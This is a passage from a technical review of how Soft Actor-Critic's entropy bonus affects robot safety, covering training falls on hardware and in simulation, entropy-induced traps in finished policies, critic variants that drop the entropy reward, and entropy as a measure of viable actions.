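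Random actions are also riskier in systems that change quickly. An inverted pendulum 20 cm tall, a crude model of a small robot tipping over, doubles its lean about every tenth of a second, or roughly every two control steps at the Minitaur's rate. After ten steps, a one-degree lean has grown to more than 20 degrees. A controller that takes a few random actions in that time may no longer be able to prevent a fall. The heating system changes so slowly that its controller could take thousands of random actions before anyone noticed.

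SAC draws fresh noise at every step, so consecutive commands can be far apart. Two consecutive uniform draws for a motor differ by more than half its range a quarter of the time. With eight motors, at least one makes such a jump on 90 per cent of steps, which is hard on gears and bearings. The reward for the Minitaur included a penalty for jerky motion, but an untrained actor has not yet learned to avoid it.

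Independent noise largely cancels out on a slow machine. A hundred pushes in random directions typically move an object ten times as far as one push, compared with a hundred times as far if they all go the same way. Smoother exploration noise reduces gear wear, but less of it cancels out.

### Learning on physical robots

Haarnoja and colleagues did not report how many times the Minitaur fell during its two hours of training in 2018, but their round figures allow an estimate. Four hundred full episodes of 500 steps would have taken 200,000 steps. The robot took about 160,000, so early endings removed about 40,000. Each could remove at most 500, so at least 80 episodes ended early. If those episodes lasted half the maximum length on average, there were about 160 of them, or one every 45 seconds of robot time.

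Some of those episodes ended because the robot had drifted too far from its starting point, so the number of falls may be lower. A failure rate of 1 per cent per step would have meant about 1,600 failures over the whole run, and the actual rate was well below that. This average doesn't show when the falls happened, so the robot could have fallen constantly at the start and not at all by the end.

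In the same paper, Haarnoja and colleagues describe a task in which failure does almost no harm. A three-fingered robot hand with nine motors learned to turn a valve to a set position. The hand couldn't fall over, and a small motor reset the valve for each new episode, so nobody had to pick anything up. Learning from camera images took 300,000 steps and 20 hours, ten times as long as the Minitaur's training. Random finger movements wasted time and wore the motors.

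Recent work on hardware mostly avoids starting from a random policy. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) reports more than 100 training sessions with SAC on a robot arm, a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled race car. All the main experiments began with a policy trained in simulation, because the team expected learning from scratch on the real robots to be highly unsafe and slow. People still had to reset the robots and intervene for safety. The main results are curves of reward per episode, which, like the curves from 2018, do not show how many falls, interventions or repairs occurred.

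Starting with a competent policy did not remove the risk of bad actions. A critic trained in simulation can overestimate the value of some actions on the real machine, and the actor then learns to choose them more often. Training was unstable on all three robots when As and colleagues updated the actor as often as the critic, as is usual. An agent can therefore become less safe during training for reasons unrelated to the entropy bonus.

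Researchers have made it more practical for robot arms to learn on hardware by automating or supervising the risky parts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SERL, which automates rewards and resets and learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects in 25 to 50 minutes each. A related system, HIL-SERL, starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets a person take over during training. It stores the person's corrections in the replay buffer so the agent can learn from them too.

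### Falls and violations in simulation

Controllers fail many times while learning in simulation, where failures are easy to count. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained PPO ten times on each of three simulated robots and recorded every fall.

| Simulated robot | Training steps | Average falls per run | Steps per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 8 million | 3,899 | 2,050 |
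| Ant, a four-legged walker | 8 million | 37,600 | 210 |
| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | 16 million | 17,458 | 920 |

The entropy weight was zero by default, so these falls happened without any bonus for acting randomly. PPO still samples its actions from a Gaussian, and some falls must come from that noise. Many others happen because the policy has not learned to walk, so setting the temperature to zero would not by itself prevent falls. On Ant, PPO ended with a reward of 259, when a successful gait needed about 2,250, and it was still falling after millions of steps.

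At its average rate, the Go1 would fall about 175 times in 160,000 steps, the length of the Minitaur's run. It probably fell more than 175 times in its first 160,000 steps, because an agent learning to walk falls most often at the start.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a cost of 1 to each step on which a robot enters a hazardous area, hits a fragile object or presses the wrong button. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend measuring the *cost rate*, the average cost per step over all of training. They reason that an unsafe step does the same harm whether it comes early or late.

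The experiments set a cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025. An agent that stayed exactly at that limit for 10 million steps would still act unsafely on 250,000 of them. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, had a considerably higher cost rate than agents trained to respect the limit. Averaged over 18 tasks, a version of PPO that penalises cost had about a quarter of plain PPO's cost rate.

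These tasks understate the danger of random movement for legged robots. The designers of Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot, made it stable enough that a uniformly random policy should keep it upright and move it around a little. But staying upright was a large part of the problem for the Minitaur.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later set of tasks based on Safety Gym, reports PPO's cost after training as a multiple of the same limit of 25. The cost was 1.9 times the limit for a simple robot driving to a series of goals, 16 times for a car pressing buttons, and 38 times for a four-legged robot that earned reward for running fast and incurred a cost for its speed.

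*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) reports average costs for SAC of 49, 392, 299 and 245 per episode on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. People who did the same tasks with a keyboard had a cost of zero. SAC earned more reward than they did on three of the four tasks, partly because its reward did not penalize cutting through hazards. These agents were already trained, so their costs are little evidence about the effect of initial randomness. PPO's costs were higher than SAC's on two tasks, and higher or lower on the other two depending on the settings, so these results show no sign that the entropy bonus made the trained agents less safe.

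Results from the end of training can also miss earlier violations. *CRAX* (2026), another set of simulated tasks, measures how far an agent's cost exceeds its limit on average during training. On a task that limits a humanoid's speed, all the constrained algorithms met the limit by the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

### Does an agent have to meet danger to learn about it?

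Critics learn about danger from accidents and near misses, so if an agent never goes near the edge of the viable set, its critic has to extrapolate where the edge is. On this view, a controller needs some early failures to learn to avoid later ones, and a policy that explores widely has those failures sooner.

Massiani and colleagues worked out how much an agent needs to know about which actions are viable. In their setting, a fixed controller proposes an action, and a learned constraint replaces it with the nearest action the constraint allows. Suppose the controller proposes 0.5 but only actions up to 0.3 are viable. The right replacement is 0.3, at a distance of 0.2. The constraint must allow 0.3 and forbid everything above 0.3 up to and including 0.7, because those actions are unviable and at least as close to 0.5 as 0.3 is. Wrongly allowing 0.9 does no harm, because 0.3 is closer to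 0.5 and will be chosen instead.

The *critical set* consists of the unviable actions that the constraint must forbid. Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint which allows the right replacement in every recoverable state produces correct behaviour if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. The agent finds these actions by following the constrained controller, without extra random exploration, because the controller may next try any dangerous action that the constraint still allows.

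A test of the idea used a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action. The craft failed four times in 20 episodes of at most ten steps each, the last time in episode 15. After the 20 episodes, its policy differed from the best safe policy by 2 per cent of the action range on average, even though the learned constraint still excluded 43 per cent of the viable combinations of state and action. The constraint's boundary was accurate only around the states and actions that the controller was likely to visit.

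When the researchers replaced the controller with a uniformly random one, the critical set grew to include every unviable action in every recoverable state, because the new controller could propose any action. After a similar number of steps, the constraint wrongly excluded only 9 per cent of the viable combinations. The result supports giving the agent some dangerous experience near its own policy, but it is a poor argument for high initial entropy, since an agent with a more random policy has more dangers to learn about.

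The proof applies to a fixed controller, but SAC's policy changes throughout training, and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues do not determine how many samples an agent needs when this happens, and it is hard to generalize from a craft with one action to a robot with 12 joints.

Learning from safe examples alone also has limits. Papadopoulos and Vouros gave an agent 40 human demonstrations per task, none of which included a violation, and let it practise without telling it when it incurred a cost. Their algorithm incurred 30 to 92 per cent less cost than SAC, but still averaged 29 to 70 per episode. The demonstrations showed the agent some safe behaviour, but not how far it could depart from that behaviour without incurring a cost. A better algorithm might have inferred more from the same examples, so this evidence is only suggestive.

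SAC can at least make good use of each failure. Ray and colleagues note that algorithms without a replay buffer have to keep experiencing unsafe events in order to learn about them. With one update per step and 256 samples per update, a fall recorded at step 1,000 of a 160,000-step run appears in about

$$256\times\log\frac{160{,}000}{1{,}000}\approx 1{,}300$$

training samples by the end. Partial knowledge of the danger helps as well. Heim and colleagues greatly reduced failures by using an estimate of which actions were safe while the agent was still learning it, although they could guarantee safety only once learning was complete.

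The other reply is that the agent can get its dangerous experience in simulation. A simulated robot can fall 37,600 times without damage, and the policy can make most of its worst mistakes before it goes onto the hardware. This argument is strong where the simulator is accurate, but weaker where success depends on details that simulators get wrong. The arm that As and colleagues trained often failed to lift a real cube because the simulator misrepresented both the contact with the gripper and the camera images. Their race car parked correctly in simulation but often overshot the target in reality. Such an error shifts the edge of the viable set, and the agent then has to find the new edge on the real machine. Ray and colleagues expected simulation to fall short especially in tasks that involve people.

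### How much of the damage comes from initial entropy?

There is little direct evidence of how many failures random action causes during learning. A clean experiment would train SAC with several values of σ₀, keep the warm-up, initial temperature and target entropy the same, and count failures during the first few thousand steps. The comparisons above change too many things at once. The PPO runs show that agents fall thousands of times without an entropy bonus, but Daneshmand and colleagues did not train SAC on the same walking tasks, so we can't tell how many falls a bonus would have added. Random actions, a barely trained critic and drift all contributed to the Minitaur's early endings.

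The joint-range calculation suggests a large effect on some machines, but it assumes that the middle of the range is safe. An untrained actor's mean action is usually close to the middle. If that corresponds to a stable stance, as with the default joint positions of a legged robot, a small σ₀ keeps the robot standing while it collects the critics' first data. In a car entering a bend, however, an untrained actor with a small σ₀ holds the wheel nearly straight and drives off the road almost every time. Reducing its entropy further makes the crash more predictable but doesn't prevent it.

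## Can the entropy bonus spoil the finished policy?

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, argue that an entropy bonus can make the finished controller worse than one trained without it. Unlike the falls and collisions of early training, this harm would persist after training ends. On their account, SAC can settle on a policy that fails at its task even with unlimited data and perfect critics, because failure sometimes allows more random action than success does.

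### A toy problem with two branches

The agent takes two actions, each a number between −1 and 1. In the starting state, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The episode ends after the second action. The discount is 0.99 and the temperature is fixed at 1.

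An agent that cares only about reward should pick a negative number, then zero, and collect its point. SAC compares the soft values of the two states, using the logarithm-of-an-integral formula for the best policy:

$$V(\text{good}) = \log\big(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\big) \approx -0.609, \qquad V(\text{bad}) = \log\big(2\,e^{-1}\big) \approx -0.307.$$

After one step of discounting, the soft Q-values are −0.603 for the good branch and −0.304 for the bad one, so SAC is more likely to choose the bad branch.

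The agent avoids the good branch only because of the entropy it would lose there. The 20-point penalty has almost no effect, because in the good state the Boltzmann policy misses the safe window about seven times in a billion and so would almost always earn its point. In the bad state, the agent's actions make no difference, so it can act uniformly at random, with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the good state, it has to stay inside a window of width 0.2, with an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61 nats. The difference of 2.30 nats is worth 2.30 points at a temperature of 1, which is more than the 2 extra points of reward from the good branch.

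An exact Boltzmann policy would take the bad branch 57 per cent of the time. SAC's squashed Gaussian has only one peak, and when Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the problem, the peak settled in the middle of the bad half. A controller that used the mean action would then lose a point every time. The Gaussian also makes the good branch look worse than the exact calculation does, because it has to be narrow to keep its tails inside the window, and a narrow Gaussian has low entropy. The trained actor's σ in the good state was 0.027, which gives an entropy of about −2.2 nats. PPO learned to take the good branch.

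### The temperature at which the choice flips

Leaving out the negligible chance of a miss, SAC prefers the good branch when

$$1 + \alpha\log 0.2 \;>\; -1 + \alpha\log 2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \alpha < \frac{2}{\log 10} \approx 0.87.$$

| Temperature α | Soft Q, good branch | Soft Q, bad branch | Chance of good branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.20 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 43% |
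| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.65 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.85 | 99.95% |

A run that starts at a temperature of 1, the default in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, therefore begins on the wrong side of the threshold. If automatic tuning lowers log α by 0.0003 per update, the temperature crosses the threshold after about 470 updates, or 21 seconds at the Minitaur's control rate. The temperature then keeps falling, because an agent that acts uniformly in the bad state has an average entropy well above the usual target of −1. The agent should switch to the good branch as long as it still visits that branch often enough for the critics to learn its value. In this toy problem, then, the harm is permanent only if the temperature is fixed.

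The threshold of 0.87 scales with the rewards, so dividing all the toy rewards by 10 lowers it to 0.087, and the temperature takes about 8,100 updates to fall that far. Real tasks can also lower the threshold. If the good state required four rotor speeds to stay within the middle tenth of their ranges, the agent would give up 9.2 nats of entropy instead of 2.3, and the threshold would be 0.22 with the original rewards. Entropy bonuses also accumulate over future steps. With a discount of 0.99, one extra nat at every future step is worth up to 100 times the temperature, or 20 points at a temperature of 0.2.

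There is a limit to how much reward the bonus can cost. Let R be a policy's expected discounted reward and H its expected discounted sum of entropies. The best policy under SAC's objective, π_soft, has the highest possible R + αH, so for any other policy π′

$$R(\pi') - R(\pi_{\text{soft}}) \;\le\; \alpha\,\big(H(\pi_{\text{soft}}) - H(\pi')\big).$$

The agent never gives up more reward than it gains in bonuses. In a given task, the reward it can lose relative to any particular policy shrinks towards zero as the temperature does.

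### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues generalise the toy problem with a construction they call the *entropy bifurcation extension*. It starts from any task and any one state s in it. Wherever an action in s used to lead to a next state s′, the construction inserts a new state in between. In the new state, one interval of actions, of width w₁, continues to s′. Another interval, of width w₂, ends the episode. The soft value of the inserted state is

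$$V = \alpha\log\big(w_1 e^{Q_1/\alpha} + w_2 e^{Q_2/\alpha}\big),$$

where Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ the value of ending. Whoever builds the extension chooses both widths and the final reward, and can therefore give V any value. A narrow interval for continuing makes the path to s′ unattractive to SAC, as the narrow window did in the toy problem.

Suppose the builder wants SAC to follow some terrible policy π in state s. The inserted states then need values that produce

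$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s).$$

Putting these Q-values into the Boltzmann formula gives exactly π. The soft value of s is still V(s), so SAC's best policy in all the other original states is unchanged. An agent that maximises only reward is unaffected, because it always continues to s′ and an extra reward of (1 − γ)V(s′) for continuing makes up for the discount on the added step.

By the theorem, such an extension exists for every task, every state and every choice of π. Applying the extension to all states at once produces a task in which SAC's best policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original, while the highest achievable reward is unchanged. More data or better exploration would not help, because the bad policy is the optimum of SAC's objective.

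The theorem shows that no temperature is safe for every task. It doesn't show how often ordinary tasks contain such traps, since the builder chooses the widths and rewards already knowing the temperature. By the inequality above, lowering the temperature in the finished task would weaken the trap. The claim about every π also needs a qualification. Two actions with the same reward and the same next state always have the same soft Q-value, so no inserted state can make SAC prefer one to the other. How much the theorem matters for real machines depends on whether their tasks resemble the construction, and some plausibly do. For example, a drone close to tipping over has few good rotor commands, while for one already tumbling, all commands are about equally bad.

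### SAC and PPO on precise control tasks

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in three simulated control tasks. In the first, a wheeled vehicle with realistic tyre slip had to follow a curved path at speed using steering and throttle. In the second, a quadrotor drone had to track a straight path by setting the speeds of its four rotors. The third used a model of OpenCat, a small four-legged robot with eight joints. They trained SAC with the temperature fixed at 0.2 and PPO with no entropy bonus, using five random seeds.

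PPO did better on all three. The quadrotor result is the most informative because the team also built a simplified version in which the agent controls only total thrust and pitch. SAC learned that version quickly but always failed on the full one, where PPO succeeded. This fits the entropy explanation, since a precise policy gives up more entropy with four action dimensions than with two. But the full version is also harder to fly, which could explain SAC's failure too.

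To see why SAC failed, the researchers trained an extra critic on the same stored data but left the entropy bonuses out of its targets. They then compared the soft and plain Q-values in critical states. When the vehicle was about to leave the path, the plain Q-values were high only in a small region of actions that braked and steered back, and PPO had learned an action in that region. The soft Q-values were high across a broad region elsewhere, and SAC steered further off the path. In a similar state, SAC gave the quadrotor too little thrust to counter gravity.

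SAC did better on three other tasks: Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing upright; and a navigation task with a wall between the agent and its goal. In the navigation task, the agent earns reward for moving straight ahead but loses 200 points if it hits the wall. PPO learned to stop in front of the wall, and its σ shrank until it no longer tried anything else. SAC's bonus kept its actions spread out, and it found the way round. On Hopper, SAC leaned further forward than was best according to the plain Q-values at that stage of training, and this risk led to better results later. An agent that ignores its current best estimate will sometimes find a better action, but the task has to let it recover from the attempts that fail.

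The comparison with PPO cannot show that entropy caused the failures, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Sabatini and colleagues have since matched PPO with a modified SAC on simulated legged robots. Changing only how SAC handles entropy is a cleaner test:

| Average return ± standard deviation | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature fixed at 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
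| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Automatic tuning raised the average on the vehicle task and lowered it on the quadrotor, and SAC still did not outperform PPO on either. The spreads are too wide for either change to be firm evidence. Tuning sets a single temperature for all states, so it can't reduce the bonus only where precision matters.

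*SAC-AdaEnt*, which the researchers built to test their explanation, makes that distinction. It trains a soft critic and a plain critic side by side. For each state in a batch, it samples several actions from the current policy and computes the cosine similarity between the two critics' Q-values for those actions. If the similarity is above a threshold, the actor learns from the soft critic as usual. Otherwise it learns from the plain one. The actor keeps its own entropy term in both cases. SAC-AdaEnt had the best average on the vehicle and the quadrotor, and did about as well as standard SAC on Hopper and the navigation task. The same change also improved soft Q-learning on the vehicle and the quadrotor, so the effect is not limited to SAC.

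Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. Comparing the two critics properly requires knowing their values across the whole action range in every state, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions. Samples from the current policy may all miss the good actions. Cosine similarity is also a weak test when Q-values share a large offset. If the soft critic assigns two actions values of 100 and 101 and the plain critic assigns them 101 and 100, the critics rank the actions in opposite order, but the cosine similarity is 0.99995.

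It is also uncertain how much of the failure comes from SAC's objective and how much from poor learning. On the vehicle task, SAC-AdaEnt earned 754 points more than SAC at a temperature of 0.2. If standard SAC had found the true optimum of its objective, the inequality implies that its policy had about 3,800 nats more entropy per episode. Over 500 steps, for example, that would be 7.5 nats more per step with only two action dimensions, which is possible only if SAC-AdaEnt's policy is nearly deterministic throughout. The comparison is rough because SAC optimises discounted return. Unless the episodes were much longer, inaccurate critics or a lack of good experience probably account for part of the gap.

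Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, found a similar pattern in a shooting task with three targets. Each hit removes a target, leaving fewer sensible actions, so SAC's objective penalises progress. Flavin and Sen suggest this is why SAC did poorly when some or all of the actions were discrete. They also found that the target entropy was too high for this task, which could explain much of the result without any trap. Over their full set of tasks, SAC with purely continuous actions performed best of all the methods they tested.

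A finished policy can also be inaccurate without falling into a trap. *Optimal operation of cryogenic calorimeters through deep reinforcement learning* (2023) applies SAC to particle detectors that operate close to absolute zero. In a test problem where the reward was the height of a mountain, the critic located the peak almost perfectly, but the centre of the policy settled beside it. The target entropy forced the Gaussian to be wider than the peak, and a wide distribution earns more on average if it is centred on the gentler slope. Lowering the target during training fixed this. (When the steep side is a hazard, the same shift can keep a policy away from it.)

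### Longer and shorter episodes

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the entropy term in the actor's loss an *entropy cost* and the one in the critics' targets an *entropy reward*. The traps above depend on the entropy reward, which also changes the agent's incentive to prolong or end an episode.

Yu and colleagues use the term *reward inflation* for the incentive to prolong an episode when entropy is positive and to end it when entropy is negative. If a task never ends, the bonus adds a similar amount everywhere, and a constant shift does not change the best policy. A time limit need not count as an ending if the critics include future value beyond the cut-off.

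The smallest example is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at one end, loses 0.05 points per step and finishes by reaching the other end. Actions from 0.8 to 1 move it towards the finish, and all others move it back. At a temperature of 0.2, a uniform policy collects an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 per step by wandering. Wandering indefinitely is worth about 9 points after discounting, whereas finishing by the shortest route loses at most 0.2 points of reward. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SAC hardly ever learned to finish.

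With automatic tuning, SAC eventually finished every time, but it took longer than versions without the inflation. While the policy stays near uniform, the entropy bonus makes wandering worthwhile until the temperature α falls to 0.072. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.0001, that takes about 10,000 updates if each one lowers log α by 0.0001. The run lasted 50,000 steps.

The damage from an entropy bonus can outlast the bonus itself, as it did in a test with a simulated two-legged robot. The robot earned up to 300 points for reaching a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell, which also ended the episode. SAC started at a temperature of 1. After about a million steps, the robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground without moving, which kept the episode going until its limit of 1,600 steps. By about 1.2 million steps the entropy reward had decayed, but the robot was still doing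 the splits at 2 million. After 5 million steps, SAC still performed well below the versions in which the entropy bonus did not inflate the reward.

Under the default settings, the entropy bonus can shift from rewarding longer episodes to penalizing them during a run. A robot whose actions consist of eight numbers starts with an entropy of about 5.4 nats and a temperature of 1, so each step adds 5.4 points. If it reaches the usual target of −8 nats at a temperature of 0.01, each step instead subtracts 0.08 points, or about 8 points over the discounted future. A walking reward of 1 point per step easily outweighs this penalty. If the task gives little reward until the end, however, the agent may do better by falling early, and a designer who sees only the task reward would have no reason to expect that.

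### Taking entropy out of the critic

Two small changes remove the inflation. *SACZero* subtracts a running average from the entropy reward, so that it is zero on average. *SACLite* drops the entropy reward altogether, which leaves the critics with the target

$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\min_{i=1,2}\bar{Q}_i(s',a').$$

The actor's loss keeps its entropy term, so the policy remains random, but the critics' estimates no longer include a bonus for states that allow randomness. In the toy problem at a temperature of 1, the Q-values become 0.99 for the good branch and −0.99 for the bad one. A Boltzmann policy then takes the good branch 88 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent. It still takes the bad branch 12 per cent of the time because the current choice is random.

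Yu and colleagues compared the three versions on a wide range of simulated tasks, with nine seeds each. The versions performed about the same on four standard locomotion tasks, including Hopper, but SACLite did much better than SAC at pushing a box and at picking one up with a robot arm. Neither of those two tasks ends early, so inflation cannot be the only problem. The average entropy reward drifts as the temperature and the policy change, so the critics have to keep adjusting to it. The entropy reward can also outweigh the task reward in particular states.

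The most relevant results for safety come from six Safety Gym tasks in which the agent had to reach goals while an adjustable penalty was used to keep violations to at most one per 2,000 steps. By the end of training, SACLite and SACZero met this limit on all six tasks, but SAC still exceeded it on the two that involved pushing an object. SACZero keeps the entropy reward and removes only its average, so its success suggests that drift in that average caused SAC's failures. The penalty's weight was already shifting the critics' targets during training, and the entropy reward shifted them further.

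Later tests mostly support these findings. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), which combines new experience with existing datasets, reports that the entropy reward lowered performance on its hardest tasks. It recommends leaving the term out as a starting point, although its locomotion settings included it. The SAC variant in *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) builds the minimum entropy into the actor's output layer and omits the entropy term from its critic targets.

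Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, tested the change on 20 Atari games, where actions are discrete. Dropping entropy from the critic while keeping it in the actor greatly improved performance when the temperature was tuned automatically. With a fixed temperature chosen carefully for each game, both versions could do well, which suggests that the problem comes from combining the entropy reward with a changing temperature. Removing entropy from the actor as well made the policy stop exploring and score about as badly as random play.

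For a controller that needs precise actions, SACLite is a simpler fix than SAC-AdaEnt because it needs no second set of critics and no threshold. But it gives up SAC's preference for states with many good options, which may help a machine avoid unsafe situations. It also does little to prevent falls early in training, because it doesn't change the untrained actor, the starting temperature or the actor's entropy term.

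## Can the entropy bonus make a policy safer?

The entropy reward steers SAC towards states that leave it many good actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues argue in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that this makes trained policies safer, as long as the designer penalises failure heavily enough.

### Entropy as a count of safe actions

Suppose a policy never takes an unviable action. In state s it then chooses only among the viable ones, and its entropy is highest when it chooses uniformly:

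$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) \le \log N(s),$$

where N(s) is the number of viable actions. Four viable actions allow up to 1.39 nats, three allow 1.10 and one allows none. (For continuous actions, N(s) becomes the width or volume of the viable region.)

These differences add up over future steps. With a discount of 0.95, four viable actions at every step give a total discounted entropy of up to 27.7 nats, and three give up to 22.0. The agent therefore keeps away from states with few viable actions and, less strongly, from states that lead to them.

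Heim and colleagues' earlier safety measure counts the viable actions in a state. Adding a viable action that leads towards states with few viable actions raises this count, even though it makes the original state riskier. Massiani and colleagues therefore use the policy's entropy instead.

Raising the temperature never lowers the total entropy of the best safe policy. Let R and H be that policy's expected discounted reward and entropy, and compare two temperatures α < β. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

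$$R_\alpha+\alpha H_\alpha \ge R_\beta+\alpha H_\beta, \qquad R_\beta+\beta H_\beta \ge R_\alpha+\beta H_\alpha.$$

Adding the two gives (β − α)(H_β − H_α) ≥ 0, so H_β is at least as large as H_α. The claim that a policy with more entropy copes better with disturbances is based on experiments, and Massiani and colleagues leave its proof to future work.

### The fenced cliff

The clearest demonstration uses a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the right-hand column. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent can move in four directions and loses 1 point per move until it arrives. The fenced version removes moves into the cliff, so the agent has three actions instead of four in the squares next to it.

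At a low temperature, the agent's most likely path runs close to the fence. As the temperature rises, the path moves away from it and takes longer. A rough calculation shows why. Passing the three cliff squares lowers the ceiling on entropy by 3 × (1.39 − 1.10) = 0.86 nats, while going one row higher costs one extra move. The detour therefore pays above a temperature of about 1.2. (The real threshold will differ, since an agent heading for the target stays well below the ceiling.)

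If the agent maximizes only entropy, it may never reach the target. When it starts on the left, it heads for the top-left corner because the route to the target passes the cliff. When it starts on the right, it goes to the target, where it can keep choosing freely among all four actions.

Because the fence makes it impossible for the agent to fall, only entropy can be keeping it away from the cliff. But entropy has a weakness as a measure of safety: it counts the actions the agent can choose from, whether or not they lead to different places. In the top-left corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, yet they count as much as the other two.

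### How large must a failure penalty be?

Nothing blocks unviable actions on a real machine, so the designer has to discourage them, for example by subtracting a penalty p from the reward whenever the agent enters a failure state. A large enough finite penalty makes the best policy completely safe if there is no entropy bonus, but no finite penalty can do so once the bonus is added, because the best policy is then a Boltzmann policy, which gives every action a nonzero probability.

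Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker result for finite sets of states and actions and deterministic dynamics. For any temperature and any small probability δ, there is a finite penalty above which the best policy takes each unviable action with probability at most δ. A large enough penalty also brings its other action probabilities as close as desired to those of the policy behind the fence. Above a finite threshold, the best policy's *mode*, its most probable action in each state, matches that policy's mode and is therefore safe.

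Their proof also gives a penalty that is sufficient to meet the limit δ:

$$p > \frac{(u_1-v_1)+\alpha\,\big(u_2+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{u_3}.$$

Here u₁ − v₁ bounds how much task reward an unviable action could gain, and u₂ bounds the entropy the agent could still collect. The denominator u₃ is the smallest discounted failure signal that can follow an unviable action. If failure comes k steps after that action, u₃ is roughly γ^k. At a discount of 0.95, a delay of 20 steps makes the required penalty 2.8 times as large, and a delay of 50 steps makes it 13 times as large. Penalising a car that can no longer avoid a wall before it hits the wall avoids much of this increase.

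The sufficient penalty also grows with the temperature, as the cliff without its fence shows. An agent that falls loses p points and then stays in the cliff, where all four actions lead back to the same square and lose no more points. The target works the same way, so apart from the penalty, falling and finishing have the same value, 27.7 times the temperature. The safe squares have a lower value, because the agent loses points when it moves and needs some precision to reach the target. At a high enough temperature, that difference exceeds any fixed penalty.

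Even with a large penalty, an agent that samples its actions carries a small risk at every step, and this risk adds up over an episode. The agent can avoid it by following the mode of its policy instead.

### Tests under action noise

Massiani and colleagues then trained SAC on two simulated machines, with temperatures fixed between 0.1 and 1 and 25 random seeds for each. The first was a pendulum that starts upright and earns the most reward when it leans 40 degrees to one side, further than its motor can hold it. Passing 90 degrees ended the episode with a 90-point penalty. The second was Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a penalty for falling. The penalty is listed as 500 points in the article's text but 300 in its table of settings.

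No outside disturbance acted on the machines during training. In the tests, the researchers ran the mode of each policy for 100 episodes and added uniform random noise to every action. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure. Noise of ±1 on the pendulum and ±0.5 on Hopper is half the largest command.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise ±1 | Pendulum, noise ±1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise ±0.5 |
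|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 92% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum results are strong. At higher temperatures the policy held the pendulum closer to upright, which reduced reward but left a larger margin. Hopper's results varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points at a temperature of 0.5 under noise of ±0.5. Its gait also became slower, and in some runs at high temperatures the policy learned to stand still. Those runs count as successes here, although a policy that keeps the robot still has little practical use.

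These tests cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the entropy reward. A policy trained at a high temperature was also trained with more noise in its own actions, and SAC's critics account for that noise. If a sampled action might tip the pendulum over, the critics assign leaning a lower value, even without an entropy reward. Massiani and colleagues mention a similar effect in Sutton and Barto's textbook version of the cliff task, where an agent that learned the value of its own partly random behaviour took a safer path without any entropy bonus. Training SACLite with the same penalties and temperatures would separate the two explanations.

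### A guarantee about return

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximum-entropy policies keep a high return under certain changes. In their simplest result, an adversary who knows the policy can alter the reward within a limit. At a temperature of 1, and up to a constant, the worst alteration replaces r(s,a) with r(s,a) − log π(a|s), which lowers the reward most for the actions the policy favours. Averaged over the policy's actions, the altered reward equals the expected original reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximising SAC's objective therefore trains the policy to do well against this adversary.

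In the second result, the adversary changes how the machine responds to actions. Let J be the maximum-entropy objective over T steps without discounting, p the dynamics during training and p̃ the altered dynamics. For positive rewards,

$$\min_{\tilde p} J(\pi;\tilde p,r) \ge \exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}(s'\mid s,a).$$

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which measures how unpredictable the machine itself is. If we leave out the entropy terms and consider a fixed sequence of rewards, the right-hand side is T times their geometric mean. Rewards of 1 and 1 then give a bound of 2, while rewards of 1.99 and 0.01, which have the same sum, give only 0.28, so the logarithm makes the agent avoid steps with very low rewards.

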